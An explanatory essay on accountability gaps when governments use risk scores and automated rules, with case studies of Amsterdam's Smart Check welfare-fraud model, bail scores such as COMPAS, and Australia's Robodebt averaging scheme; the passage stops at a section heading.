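# Predictive analytics and robots in government and corporate decisions: how accountability shifts and how it can be restored

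## What decision support is, and what it means to be accountable for a decision

Predictive analytics uses patterns in past records to estimate how likely something is in a new case, such as whether a tax return is fraudulent or a borrower will default. Governments and companies use these estimates, along with simpler software that applies fixed rules, to decide whom to investigate, pay, hire, insure or dismiss. A few also use robots to deal with the public. A person harmed by one of these decisions usually wants to know who made it, why, and who can correct it. Sometimes there is an accountability gap, which means that a decision harms someone and no person or organization has to explain it, correct it or answer for it.

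### Rules, scores and robots

The oldest decision software applies a fixed rule to every case. People write the rule in advance. In the Netherlands, a speed camera photographs a number plate, and a computer network turns the record into a fine at a set tariff. Like the camera system, a bank's system that charges every overdrawn account the same fee applies its rule without making a prediction.

A statistical prediction comes from a model fitted to historical data, often by machine learning, where no programmer writes out the rule. The model gives each person or case a risk score, a number for how likely it is that, for example, a tax return is fraudulent or a loan applicant will default. The score affects people only once somebody chooses a threshold, the score above which the organisation treats a case differently, for example by sending it to an investigator. The number of people wrongly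 placed above the threshold depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the predicted trait. Where fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate model will flag many honest people.

How an organisation uses software's output is separate from how the software computes it. Decision support is software that advises a human, who formally makes the decision. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes one such model, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to combine administrative records into risk scores for child welfare screening. A recruiter who reads a ranked list of applicants before choosing whom to interview is also using decision support.

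A solely automated decision is one that an organisation makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, as when an online lender refuses a loan within seconds. Such decisions are routine in government. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of Dutch child-benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. Fraud-risk rules picked out the other tax returns for an official to handle, so software also determined which returns a person saw.

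An interactive robot is a physical machine that senses people and responds to them, whether it acts by itself or a person controls it remotely. Police might steer one to a door to talk to whoever is inside, or a shopping centre might have one patrol its corridors at night. Robots are relevant here because they can gather the data for a decision or carry the decision out.

### Who has to answer, and to whom

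In politics, "accountability" often means little more than decent conduct in office. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever receives the account, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of software development with AI agents, still treats this as the governance literature's definition.

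The definition also works as a checklist, because any one of its parts can be missing while the others are in place. Suppose an agency stops a woman's housing benefit after her claim gets a high fraud score.

| Part | What to ask | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who made the choice that stopped the payment? | The agency and the software firm each name the other |
| Forum | Who can demand an account? | She never learns of the score, so she takes it to nobody |
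| Explanation | Can the actor give reasons for this case? | Staff know the score but not what raised it |
| Questions | Can the forum press further? | The firm treats the model as a trade secret |
| Judgement | Can the forum find the decision wrong? | A tribunal examines the letter and never the model |
| Consequences | What happens to the actor then? | The agency repays her and leaves the threshold where it was |

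Consequences need not be formal penalties. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Bovens uses the possibility of consequences to distinguish being held to account from volunteering information. By the same test, publishing a model's code is not accountability, because a forum can use the code but nobody in particular has to look at it. Consulting the public before launch is not accountability either, because accountability concerns past conduct.

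Accountability, moral responsibility and legal liability are different things. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguishes responsibility, which is having contributed to an outcome, from accountability, which is having to answer for it. A programmer can contribute to a wrongful decision without ever having to answer for it, while a minister answers in parliament for software that a predecessor ordered. Moral responsibility also requires more than causing harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who breaks a tube of poison and causes deaths. The scientist does not deserve blame if the tube broke because of a stumble, but deserves a great deal if the scientist dropped it on purpose.

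Someone is legally liable for an outcome if the law can make them pay compensation or punish them for it. Under strict liability, this can happen even if they did nothing wrong. Payment does not prove liability, since a defendant can settle without admitting it. The Australian government did so when it paid A$112 million to settle a class action over Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised false welfare debts (Ng 2025, *Technology and Public Law*).

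### Many hands, learning machines and system designers

The oldest explanation of the gap is the problem of many hands, which Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in different ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The same problem arose when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody had checked them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. Many people were at fault, but it was difficult to say how much of the result each was responsible for.

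Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign accountability. It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member alike, or each individual for their own part. The last is morally the most satisfactory but the hardest to carry out. Thompson favours it but concedes that the harm is often greater than the sum of the individual contributions. He advises describing the failure narrowly, because it may be possible to identify who skipped the usual safety precautions even when no one can say who caused the oil spill. In the same way, it may be possible to identify who set a benefit system's threshold without a test. Thompson also proposes that organisations appoint named overseers to watch for structural defects and take the blame if they fail to do so.

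The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), described a harder case, in which nobody is responsible. He argues that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. An operator who runs an ordinary machine according to its manual is responsible for what it does, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The lift has no defect, because it learns by trial and error, which makes some errors unavoidable. Its manufacturer could not have predicted this one, and nobody in the building ordered it. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so it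 will face harms for which it can justly hold nobody responsible.

The main reply is that people chose to build and use the machine, and can answer for that choice. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy and injures a cyclist during a seizure. She is responsible even though she could not control the car, because she knew of the risk, was able to weigh it, and drove anyway. People are responsible if they caused the harm, were able to deliberate, and knew what they ought to know, even if they had no control at the moment of the accident. The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, points out that strict liability already holds people liable for outcomes they could not control. Societies can set up such practices for learning machines too.

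The disagreement is about whether responsibility requires control, and for risk scores the reply looks stronger. A gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm, but a wrong fraud flag is easy to foresee, and a deployer can test a scoring model that stays fixed between updates before using it on anyone. Matthias sets statistical knowledge aside because knowing how 97% of lifts perform guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But an agency that scores a hundred thousand claims is in effect accepting an error rate, and it can answer for that rate. Less predictable systems are different. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that, under formally specified conditions, accountability is impossible in collectives of humans and AI agents.

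The reply also brings back the problem of many hands. The agency may have chosen to deploy the system, but a minister wanted savings, a manager signed the contract and an analyst picked the threshold, so it is unclear where inside the organisation the choice that matters was made.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) draws on the history of two Dutch public services, student grants and traffic fines. Grant officials once had wide discretion, the freedom to choose within the rules, and most of them knew their students. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. A girl might get a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats and argued that their case-by-case choices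 were in effect the policy.

Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer issued the decisions, and a person assessed a case only if the student objected.

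The discretion had moved to the system designers, who decided what vague legal terms would mean in the software. For instance, the administrative court later rejected the reading of the travel-expense rules that they had built into the student-finance system. A designer's misreading affects every student in the country, far more people than one prejudiced official deals with. The old checks also fit designers poorly, because a superior's signature and an appeal to a court deal with single cases, while designers write general rules, which is normally a legislature's work. Bovens and Zouridis therefore saw mainly a problem of political control, and they noted that the Dutch had never openly debated whether they wanted the change.

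The argument rests on only two cases, both from large agencies that apply if-then law in bulk, and it does not automatically extend to teaching or policing. Later research reviewed by Zouridis and colleagues supports it only in part. Some studies found that front-line staff keep some discretion, for example in what they enter into the system. Zouridis and colleagues also identify a new group with discretion, the data analysts who search for patterns that suggest whom to check. They report that after years of additions to old software, the decision rules in the Dutch child-benefit and tax systems had become "virtually untraceable", even for IT experts. Ministers and senior managers still formally approve every change, so there is an actor to hold accountable, but it is doubtful whether they could give the explanation that accountability requires.

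Santoro applies the argument to current AI systems, where a human reviewer comes in at the end to approve outputs after other people have settled the objectives, data and trade-offs. The article is an opinion piece, and its fullest example is an invented city, but the Dutch agencies had already experienced the same mechanism.

### What the tools do well and badly

The older arrangement, in which officials decided without such software, had faults too. Ng cites American adjudicators in high-volume programmes, some of whom granted 3% of claims and others 88%, a spread so wide that immigration researchers speak of "refugee roulette". Delays also do harm. In 2017 the average wait in US social security cases was over 605 days, and 10,000 claimants died that year before their hearing. Software works through such queues quickly and treats like cases alike, regardless of details an official might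 notice, such as whether a claimant came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where they were fully supported by an expert system, a program that encodes specialist rules. Most of the errors occurred where the system covered only part of the problem and officials relied on it too heavily.

But software applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a sound one. According to Ng, Robodebt's faulty method produced wrong or inflated debts for more than 600,000 people. Errors can also spread between agencies. The income figure that the Dutch tax computer determines goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to calculate means-tested payments. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff sometimes could not delete a decision the agency had withdrawn and could only attach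 a note that it was inaccurate.

Rigidity is another problem. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this under the automated scheme. Bovens and Zouridis call this a new form of arbitrariness, caused by ignoring circumstances rather than by favouritism. Opacity makes both problems harder to find. Rule-based systems become hard to understand after decades of patching, while a neural network, a model that stores what it has learned as numerical weights, is hard to understand from the start. Matthias explains that it contains no list of what it has learned, so people can only run test cases and observe the results.

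Whether a tool improves on the officials it replaces therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone tested it before it ran and whether anyone can stop it afterwards.

### The path of a decision

The woman who lost her housing benefit learned of the decision from a letter. The process had begun much earlier, at the design stage, when people at the agency decided what would count as fraud and which records to use. Software then applied a rule or produced a score, and her claim came out above the threshold. A person with the authority to change the software's output may then have examined it, a step called human review. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong. They can also become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

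The agency is the deployer, the body that uses the system on people. It often gets the software from a supplier, the firm that built or sold it, and their contract can determine whether anyone at the agency is able to explain the model. Delivery is the moment when the decision reaches the affected person, by letter, through a frozen payment or, in a few settings, from a robot. Contestability is that person's practical ability to challenge the decision and have it corrected.

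Even a successful challenge may correct only her own case. Finding out whether the same fault affected other claimants requires an algorithmic audit, a systematic test of a whole system's accuracy, fairness or lawfulness. Auditors can expose a fault and recommend a remedy, but Bovens observes that public audit offices usually cannot enforce one. They need a parliament willing to press the minister to adopt it.

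## How a prediction selects people, and who makes the choices inside it

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for officials to investigate. At the time, a caseworker read each application and sent the doubtful ones to the investigations department. Investigators could ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Applicants might not receive the money until the investigation was finished. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped the model would let them investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of investigations.

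Outsiders can follow the making of Smart Check unusually closely because the city released the system's code, documents and test results. The main technical account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that has examined such systems in five European countries. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which Lighthouse reported with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, covers the people who made the decisions. Data protection law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and gave them the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures mean little.

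### Choosing the target and the labels

Designers first decide what the model will predict. Often nobody has recorded the outcome an agency cares about, so the designers predict something that is on record. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls the outcome the agency cares about the construct and the recorded stand-in the target. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Courts want to know who will commit a crime or miss a hearing, but nobody has a record of every crime, so the score predicts re-arrest within two years or failure to appear. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law. Allegheny County's child welfare score has a similar problem, because its construct is maltreatment and its target is placement in foster care or repeated referrals within two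 years.

Smart Check's target was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". That is somebody's judgement, and it can cover a form filled in wrongly as well as a deliberate lie. The choice of target also determines what the agency looks for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build a model to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. The welfare department had already been working on a tool to find faulty applications for two years when it first showed benefit recipients its plan in the autumn of 2021. When an agency buys a finished model, the supplier has usually chosen the target already. Wang and colleagues regard such a purchase as handing policy-making to the developer.

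The model also needs past cases, each labelled with the supposedly right answer. Amsterdam used 3,400 earlier investigations of welfare recipients, and it admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The earlier investigators had therefore set the standard that the model would reproduce, presumably without knowing it. If they had been too ready to find fault with one ethnic group, the model would give members of that group higher scores. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam AI laboratory that the city consulted, raised this problem with historical data.

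These cases were also unrepresentative of the population, because an official had already picked out each one. More than half carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Nobody knew what investigations of the people who weren't picked would have found. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it can distort comparisons between groups. If officials investigate one group on weaker grounds, fewer of its investigations turn anything up, and the group looks more honest in the training data than it is. Investigating a random sample of applications would have avoided the problem, but it would have intruded on the privacy of people nobody suspected.

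### Features, model and threshold

Smart Check calculated its score from 15 features, including previous benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and it avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. Data scientists usually choose the features, and so decide which facts about a person may count against them. In Amsterdam, comments from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, also led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the committee wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the model disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and the committee had no way to hold anyone accountable for that decision.

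The data scientists chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates the score by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a particular applicant's score. A more opaque model might have been more accurate, though not necessarily by much. The American credit-scoring company FICO kept its simpler models after finding that complex ones did only slightly better. Explaining a score helps an applicant who wants reasons, but it doesn't show whether the labels used to train the model were right.

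An application went to investigators if its score was above 0.56. Where to set that threshold depends on how many needless investigations are acceptable for each real problem found. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites criminal justice estimates in which missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Because the estimates vary so widely, choosing a threshold is a policy decision rather than a technical one. The city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the data Smart Check used but not the threshold. City councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

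The Public Safety Assessment, a bail score that dozens of American jurisdictions use, divides the work differently. Scientists with foundation funding built the scores, which are the same everywhere, and each jurisdiction has its own framework for turning them into a recommendation (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). At least on paper, this leaves the value choice to each jurisdiction. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is unclear how the thresholds in one widely circulated version were chosen.

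Staffing also matters, because a flag helps only if someone has time to act on it. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models programmes that contact people selected by a score. Thresholds that ignored staff capacity did substantially worse than the best available ones, even when the people with the highest scores also gained most from the contact.

Finally, someone has to decide what happens after an application is flagged. In Amsterdam, one enforcement employee would check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third, in another department, would decide on the benefit. The city therefore maintained that it was not automating any decision. But an investigation burdens the applicant even if the benefit is eventually granted. An agency that phoned flagged applicants to offer help with the form could accept far more false alarms than one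 that sent an inspector to their door.

### Whose applications the model wrongly flagged

The city ran the first model on recent applications in 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results by nationality. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| Measure | Question | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
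|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How much of the group did the model flag? | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | How many of its flags were wrong? | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate | How many people with nothing to investigate did it flag? | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | How much of the whole group did it wrongly flag? | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Base rate | How much of the group was worth investigating? | about 60% | about 47% |
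| False negative rate | How many people worth investigating did it miss? | about 41% | about 56% |

The base rates can be calculated from the share of applicants the model wrongly flagged. Among non-Dutch applicants, these were 17.68% of the whole group and 43.88% of those with nothing to investigate. People with nothing to investigate therefore made up about 40% of the group (17.68/43.88), and the other 60% were worth investigating. The same calculation for Dutch applicants (13.70/25.86) gives about 53% with nothing to investigate and 47% worth investigating.

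Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure. It flagged a larger share of them than of Dutch applicants, and the same was true among applicants who had done nothing wrong (the false positive share). But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake (the false discovery rate). Officials had to decide which measure mattered, and they chose the false positive share because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they considered it a measure of efficiency.

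The reasoning is humane, but the measure they picked makes the problem look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off by false positive share, but 70% worse off by false positive rate, which counts only people with nothing to investigate. The measures differ because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so the wrong flags fell on fewer people. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to exactly 13.70%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

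Could a better choice of weights or thresholds have made all the measures equal? Chouldechova shows why not, using an identity that holds for any group and any threshold:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flags that are right (one minus the false discovery rate), and FNR is the false negative rate. The formula comes from counting flags. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of people with nothing to investigate, gives the FPR.

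If Amsterdam's flags had been right two-thirds of the time for both groups, and the model had missed 41% of the problem cases in both, only the base rate p would differ. The term p/(1 − p) is about 1.48 for the non-Dutch group and 0.89 for the Dutch group, so the false positive rates would be 44% and 26%. Nearly all of the original gap would remain. It would disappear only if the base rates were equal, the model made no mistakes, or the model flagged nobody.

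The same arithmetic lay behind an earlier dispute about COMPAS. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the supplier, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. In the data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova shows that with reoffending rates that far apart, both findings could be true, and no threshold would have satisfied both sides.

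The identity rules out making everything equal at once, but several gaps can still shrink together. Lighthouse's stronger conclusion, that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, therefore does not follow. If better data let the designers halve both the false positive rate and the false negative rate in each group, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 percentage points to 9, the gap in false negative rates from 15 to 7, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6 to 1. The gap in the share flagged would also fall slightly, from 18 to 16. The trade-off is much weaker for designers who can reduce a model's errors than for those who can only shift them from one group to another.

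The base rates may also be unreliable, because they measure what officials labelled as worth investigating. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. If the test cases came from people the caseworkers had already flagged, those errors alone could make the non-Dutch base rate look higher.

### Reweighting and the pilot

The first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they corrected this bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Cases labelled investigation-worthy now counted for more if the person had a Western nationality and for less if not. They did the opposite for cases with nothing to investigate. After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged both groups almost equally often.

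The team did not try to correct other differences. The first model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice because it had not checked whether applicants had children. De Zwart had similarly warned that treating two broad groups equally does not guarantee equal treatment for smaller groups within them, such as women with a migration background.

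Even so, Amsterdam tested far more than most. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. In internal tests, the reweighted model looked fairer and 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

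The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse (the Algorithm Register gives April to July). It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely as theirs to turn up a problem. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

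The extra flags are the easier failure to explain. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, and a threshold that suits such a population is too low for one in which problems are rare. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 applicants (7%) are worth investigating, and that the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants carried over unchanged. The model would correctly flag about 31 of the 70, but it would also flag about 240 of the other 930. Only about 11% of its flags would be right, compared with 60% in the city's figures for the first model. At the 3% fraud rate that the Participation Council cited, about 5% would be right. The actual pilot did not go that badly, so the error rates evidently changed. The 7% is also only the share that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows the true base rate. But whatever the exact error rates and base rate, a larger share of flags will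 be wrong when the target is rarer.

Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess by raising the threshold, although that would also have missed more of the real problems. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Weights that had suited one set of applicants may not have suited the next. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications leave fairly few wrong flags to compare between groups.

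The project team wanted about another year of testing. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. He later explained that continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. In this case, at least, a named person gave reasons to an elected body that could criticise them. But the city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that this was "a bit like no decision".

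### Whether a good prediction makes a good decision

Wang and colleagues think that projects like this usually fail, and for reasons that better engineering cannot remove. They criticise what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Going through 387 articles, reports and web pages, they found 47 examples and studied eight that were especially consequential, including COMPAS and the Allegheny County score. They make seven objections:

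- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The target may be a poor stand-in for the construct.
- The training data may not resemble the people whom the model will score.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Error rates differ between groups.
- Proper appeals would use up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. They conclude that people should treat such systems as illegitimate unless the developer can justify them, and offer 27 questions that a developer ought to answer first.

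Smart Check falls outside their definition because it imitated officials' past judgements rather than predicting a future event. It still had at least three of the seven problems: a doubtful target, unrepresentative training data and unequal errors. So an agency cannot avoid the objections just by predicting what its own staff would say.

The case against the systems that do fit the definition has limits. The eight examples are not a random sample, and much of the evidence is circumstantial, sometimes because the developers disclosed so little. The seven objections also differ in strength. On accuracy, Wang and colleagues rely partly on a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in which people with little or no legal expertise predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly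 the same result, but on the three other datasets they tried, algorithms predicted more accurately than people. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn immediately whether each prediction was right, as is the case for judges setting bail.

The best-known evidence in favour of prediction also concerns bail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared an algorithm with the judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. They faced the selective labels problem too, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They addressed this partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could achieve these gains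 while also reducing racial disparities.

These large effects come from a simulation in which releases followed the algorithm, but real judges can disagree with a score. In a randomised trial in Utah, which Imai and colleagues ran and analysed, judges given the Public Safety Assessment still set cash bail against its recommendation in 46.1% of all cases.

There is also a deeper difficulty. A bail score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail. A judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Imai and colleagues set out the four possibilities:

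| | Not rearrested with cash bail | Rearrested with cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Not rearrested without it** | Safe: bail is unnecessary | Backlash: bail makes things worse |
| **Rearrested without it** | Preventable: bail works | Hopeless: bail makes no difference |

A risk score adds together the chances in the bottom row. The benefit of bail is the chance that a defendant is "preventable" minus the chance that bail will backfire. Two defendants can therefore have the same high score even if bail would help with one and be useless for the other. Simple records of past cases can't settle whether bail helps. In Utah cases where the judge had not seen the score, 9.8% of defendants were rearrested within two years when the judge released them and the score also indicated release. The figure was 23.1% when the judge set bail and the score indicated against release. That might mean that bail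 does harm, but it might equally mean that judges set bail for riskier people. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would take the effect of the decision into account. They have worked out the statistics but have not built a score for courts to use. Their method assumes that researchers can see everything that influenced the judges, which is plausible in Utah, where judges decided from written files without a hearing, but less so in most courtrooms.

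Sometimes a prediction is enough to make a decision. Kleinberg and three co-authors give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Everyone knows what an umbrella does, and carrying one doesn't affect the weather, so all you need is the forecast. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem like this. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) think prediction alone is enough in many cases. Their co-authors include Angelina Wang and Sayash Kapoor, who led the earlier critique.

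Smart Check looks fairly close to the umbrella case. If an application contains a mistake, an investigator can find it, and investigating does not change whether the mistake was there. The model therefore seems to have failed more because of its labels, training sample and threshold than because anyone confused predicting with intervening. But the city also had the wider aim of keeping residents out of debt, and for that it would have needed to know whether an investigation helps people more than, say, a clearer form.

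In other fields, the main uncertainty is often how well the intervention works, and results vary. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence that these systems improve social outcomes as slim or inconsistent. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Wisconsin's system for predicting which school pupils would drop out had little or no effect. Warning a school that a pupil is at risk helps only if the school has something useful to offer.

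If an intervention helps some people more than others, somebody must also decide whether to give it to those at greatest risk or to those who would gain most. Many American cities ranked homeless people with a vulnerability questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which puts the worst-off first. That is a defensible moral position, but giving housing to the people it would help most could keep more people off the streets. Raji and colleagues want agencies to debate this choice openly. In practice, many agencies made it by adopting the VI-SPDAT, which was free to download, after the federal government told them to standardise their assessments.

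Moon and Guha (2026) show mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that ranking itself also creates inequalities when there is little to hand out. For example, suppose two groups of 100 people each need housing, and the top category includes 30 people from the first group but only 3 from the second. The groups do equally well if there are homes for everyone, but if there are only 33 homes, people in the first group are ten times as likely to get one. This happens even though the rule treats everyone in the same category alike, and the scores may be perfectly accurate.

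*Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) still found substantial benefits from targeting individuals, compared with untargeted allocation, in a model fitted to a highly segregated city. But Raji and colleagues cite work suggesting that expanding access to a service often improves welfare more than making predictions more accurate. An agency with half a million euros to spend should at least compare the two options. Amsterdam councillor Elisabeth IJmker wondered whether the city could have used the money to hire more people for personal contact with residents.

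Wang and colleagues suggest other replacements for prediction, including simple eligibility categories and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that the alternatives affect whether a predictive system is legitimate, which weakens the case for treating all such systems as illegitimate by default. Amsterdam's alternative was a group of caseworkers who had their own biases. The demand that deployers prove their case before using a model on people is easier to defend. Amsterdam came close to meeting it, and the city learned from its testing that the model did not work. The same demand could reasonably apply to the caseworkers. The city promised a report on bias in their decisions but has put it off several times.

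## When software applies a rule that is wrong or unlawful

Amsterdam tried its model on real applications for about three months, found that it did not work and dropped it. Australia ran Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, for more than four years. The scheme used a simple calculation rather than a prediction, and that calculation gives the wrong answer for many people. Officials wrote it into software, applied it to hundreds of thousands of past benefit claims and left each person to disprove the result.

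### How Robodebt produced a debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, started with 866,857 cases in which its own records disagreed with the tax office's. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection that an advocacy group made from the public inquiry's report, describes what happened next:

1. **Data matching.** Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had declared to Centrelink.
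2. **Letter.** If the two differed, the department told the person to go online and explain why.
3. **Averaging.** If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or accepted the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period under review.
4. **Debt.** Where the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department claimed the difference back, often with a 10% penalty. It could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

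The fault was in the third step, because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefit for the other 13 with no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights on benefit. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$530 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

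| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$530 | A$80 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,890 | A$1,040 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$5,850 |

This person declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but with the penalty the bill comes to A$6,435.

Averaging would have done no harm here if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because all the income would have stayed in the working fortnights. But uneven earnings can produce a false debt even for someone who claims all year. In this example, the benefit falls to zero once a fortnight's pay reaches A$1,160, and anything earned above that makes no difference. Averaging moves the excess into lower-paid fortnights, where it does reduce the benefit. The Conversation connects the error to Jensen's inequality, a mathematical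 result about how applying a formula to an average can give a different answer from averaging the formula's results. By its count, the department raised about 567,000 debts through averaging, and the government conceded in 2020 that about 470,000 of them (83%) were false.

The department had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person agreed that the figure was right. Compliance officers used to examine the file and could ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the department accepted the tax office's figure unless the person could contradict it, which sometimes required evidence of earnings from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep.

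This reversed the burden of proof. Normally a government that claims a debt has to prove it, but Robodebt treated missing evidence as grounds for a debt. It therefore fell hardest on people who had moved house, lost their payslips or were too ill to deal with the letter, all of which are unrelated to whether they were overpaid.

### Who knew that it was unlawful

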